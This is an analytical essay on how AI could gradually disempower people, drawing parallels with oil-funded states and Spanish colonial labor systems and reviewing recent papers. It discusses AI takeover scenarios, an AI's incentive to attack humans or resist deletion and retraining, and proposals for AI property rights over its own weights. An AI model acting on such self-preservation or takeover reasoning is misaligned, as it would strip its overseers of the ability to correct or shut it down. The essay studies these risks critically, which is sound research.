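Some governments already get much of their revenue from selling oil or another resource, so they depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its income to keep the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. They expect a government funded by AI profits to respond less to its citizens for the same reasons.

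Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how far revenue from labor could fall. If capital receives a share *α* of income, the most a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *ε* measures how much the taxable labor base responds to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, an invented value, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, but under 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent.

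Irwin and colleagues then overstate the comparison by claiming that most citizens of states like Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and services. Those two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

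Oil revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Being needed is also not enough to give people influence. The Gulf states' economies rely heavily on foreign workers, who have even fewer political rights than the citizens. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. An AI might replace them too, which would make a government more independent of its people than any oil state has been.

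To keep public revenue from collapsing, Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Only final consumers would pay it, so the government would still have some reason to want people who could afford AI services. But if those people got their money from the government, the tax would do little to restore their influence.

### What being needed did for native communities

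The colonial history supports part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because Spanish dependence on native labor gave communities some bargaining power. They used it when they fled the draft, sued over tribute, or refused to send workers. Flight worked partly because farmers and merchants elsewhere would hire the people who left. If nobody needed human labor, a person who left one AI-run institution would have no other employer to go to. Shulman thinks hiding would also be harder, because an AI that controlled a territory could monitor people through their phones and cameras.

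But dependence did not prevent overwork or mass death. On Hispaniola the Spanish relied on the islanders for food and gold, yet forced labor and disease killed most of them within about two decades. Patel's explanation for why colonizers spare people therefore describes the colonizers' interests better than their actions.

One reason is that the person who profited from overwork often didn't bear the loss. If a mine owner at Potosí injured a drafted worker, the worker's community still owed its full quota the next year. The Spanish as a group needed Indigenous people to stay alive, but each mine owner could gain by overworking the men he had. Disease also killed people regardless of whether the Spanish needed them.

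Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past institutions did terrible things while they relied on people, but argue that this reliance at least caused such systems to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. This check worked very slowly in Peru, where the Potosí mita continued for almost a century after the native population's long decline ended. If institutions stopped depending on people, people would lose a real protection, though it had often been too weak to keep them alive.

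The encomenderos are a closer parallel to gradual disempowerment than the communities they ruled. The king gradually stopped needing them, but many kept their titles and part of the income for generations after losing most of their power. Some of Moctezuma's heirs received pensions long after any government needed them, but supporting one family is cheap. An AI economy might be rich enough to support everyone, but it is less clear who would make sure that it did.

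People can also have bargaining power without being useful. The Chichimecs of northern Mexico paid no tribute, but they fought so well that the Spanish had to buy peace. Native people with neither kind of leverage could fare much worse. Across much of eastern North America, English settlers and later the United States wanted native peoples' land more than their labor, and once the newcomers were strong enough, they drove many of those peoples off it.

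### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when something threatens them. He says the feedback loops in these accounts only make the danger worse, and that the accounts omit the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse it, such as organized opposition and political conflict. Different countries might also adopt AI at different speeds.

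He also stresses that people react to what they expect, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any AI could take control.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that the pressures on companies, governments and culture would reinforce one another, so trying to use one of the three to restrain another might fail. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it does not explain how resistance would unfold, which is what Jedlička asks.

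In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain the mechanism in more detail. In this account, governments chase visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Experts on long-term problems leave or get reassigned, and officials hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation seems slow. Eventually the government lacks the skills to challenge the AI's decisions, and rebuilding them costs more than anyone will spend. Elections and budgets continue, but people no longer make the real choices.

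In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of governments, so they are a poor basis for a forecast. Sahoo's loops also mostly reinforce one another, which leaves Jedlička's main objection unanswered.

The Spanish case suggests that Jedlička is right about conflict, but that conflict might not restore people's influence. Túpac Amaru II's revolt ended the corregidores' forced sales, but it also led the Crown to weaken the kurakas and left Spanish rule in place. People would probably resist an AI most effectively while it still needed their labor, so it matters a great deal whether the alarm comes before that need ends.

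### Whether trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that law could give humans and AIs a reason to cooperate. They propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The proposal does not depend on whether an AI is conscious.

Under present law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it if its goals are not what the company wants. An AI that cares about its goals therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with invented payoffs:

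| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. A treaty would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

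Courts could enforce small bargains, though. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Suppose each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only *δ* times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than

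3 / (1 − *δ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A party that valued each successive trade 1 percent less would put the whole future of trading at just 300. Frequent trading helps, since with one trade a day the condition holds as long as a party discounts the future by less than about 20 percent a year.

The bigger difficulty is that an AI might expect to stop needing people. If it thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that trade with humans would become worthless, the expected value of trading would be 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. They think this may be a long way off, because an AI could be better than people at everything and still hire them for its least valuable tasks, to save its own time for the rest. Some trade could continue for that reason, but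 it might not pay people enough to live on.

Spanish rule also shows how rights can fail when one side is much stronger. Native lords had royal privileges and access to courts, but Toledo could still burn most of the Wanka lords' legal papers. Contracts with an AI would protect people only while courts could enforce them against it.

Giving AIs rights could make that harder. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI should have an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers it needs. The paper raises the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept these rights and later turn on people, and answers that it would have rational reasons to remain loyal. Even if loyalty is likely, an inalienable right would rule out retraining the AI if it proved disloyal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes weighing AI rights against human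 ones, with due process, so that people could still shut down a dangerous system. This would be safer for people, but an AI that knew they could switch it off would have less reason to trust them.

### Three possible outcomes

An AI that gained control of human institutions could keep them with people in them, keep them without people, or replace them.

| Outcome | What it might look like | What people could still do |
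|---|---|---|
| Institutions kept with people | An AI directs a ministry or company, but human engineers, clerks and soldiers do essential work | Refuse orders, strike, leave or expose the AI |
| Institutions kept without people | Companies, courts and elections continue, but AIs do the work and prepare the decisions | Use their legal rights, if anyone enforces them |
| Institutions replaced | AIs run their own industry and no longer use human laws or markets | Very little, unless the AIs care about them |

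The first outcome is closest to what the Spanish did with the altepetl and the ayllu. People in it would have some bargaining power, but the mita shows that they could still suffer badly.

An AI might keep companies, contracts and property records without needing people to run them. This has no real precedent, because every institution the Spanish inherited needed people to run it. The AI might keep these institutions because they are a convenient way to organize work and because familiar institutions cause less alarm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a corporation that AIs would run and humans would own. A court could take the corporation's assets if it broke the law, which would give the AIs a reason to obey the law. The owners could profit without doing any of the work, but only as long as someone enforced their ownership.

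People might still live well in the second outcome. Shulman argues that weak people can be safe if the institutions around them aim to protect their rights, and that AI assistants loyal to their users could explain complicated choices and act for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because competition could push the whole system away from what people want even if each AI followed its instructions. Shulman and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about whether good assistants could help people act together or would only help each person compete.

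The third outcome would require something like Shulman's seed. An AI with its own factories would not need human institutions, just as settlers who brought their own farmers and laborers did not need native ones.

An AI could also move from one outcome to another. It might automate an office's paperwork years before it could repair a power line, and technicians would then keep their bargaining power longer than officials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, people who had handed most of a government's work to AI could still recover, as long as they kept the skills to do the work and the power to take it back.
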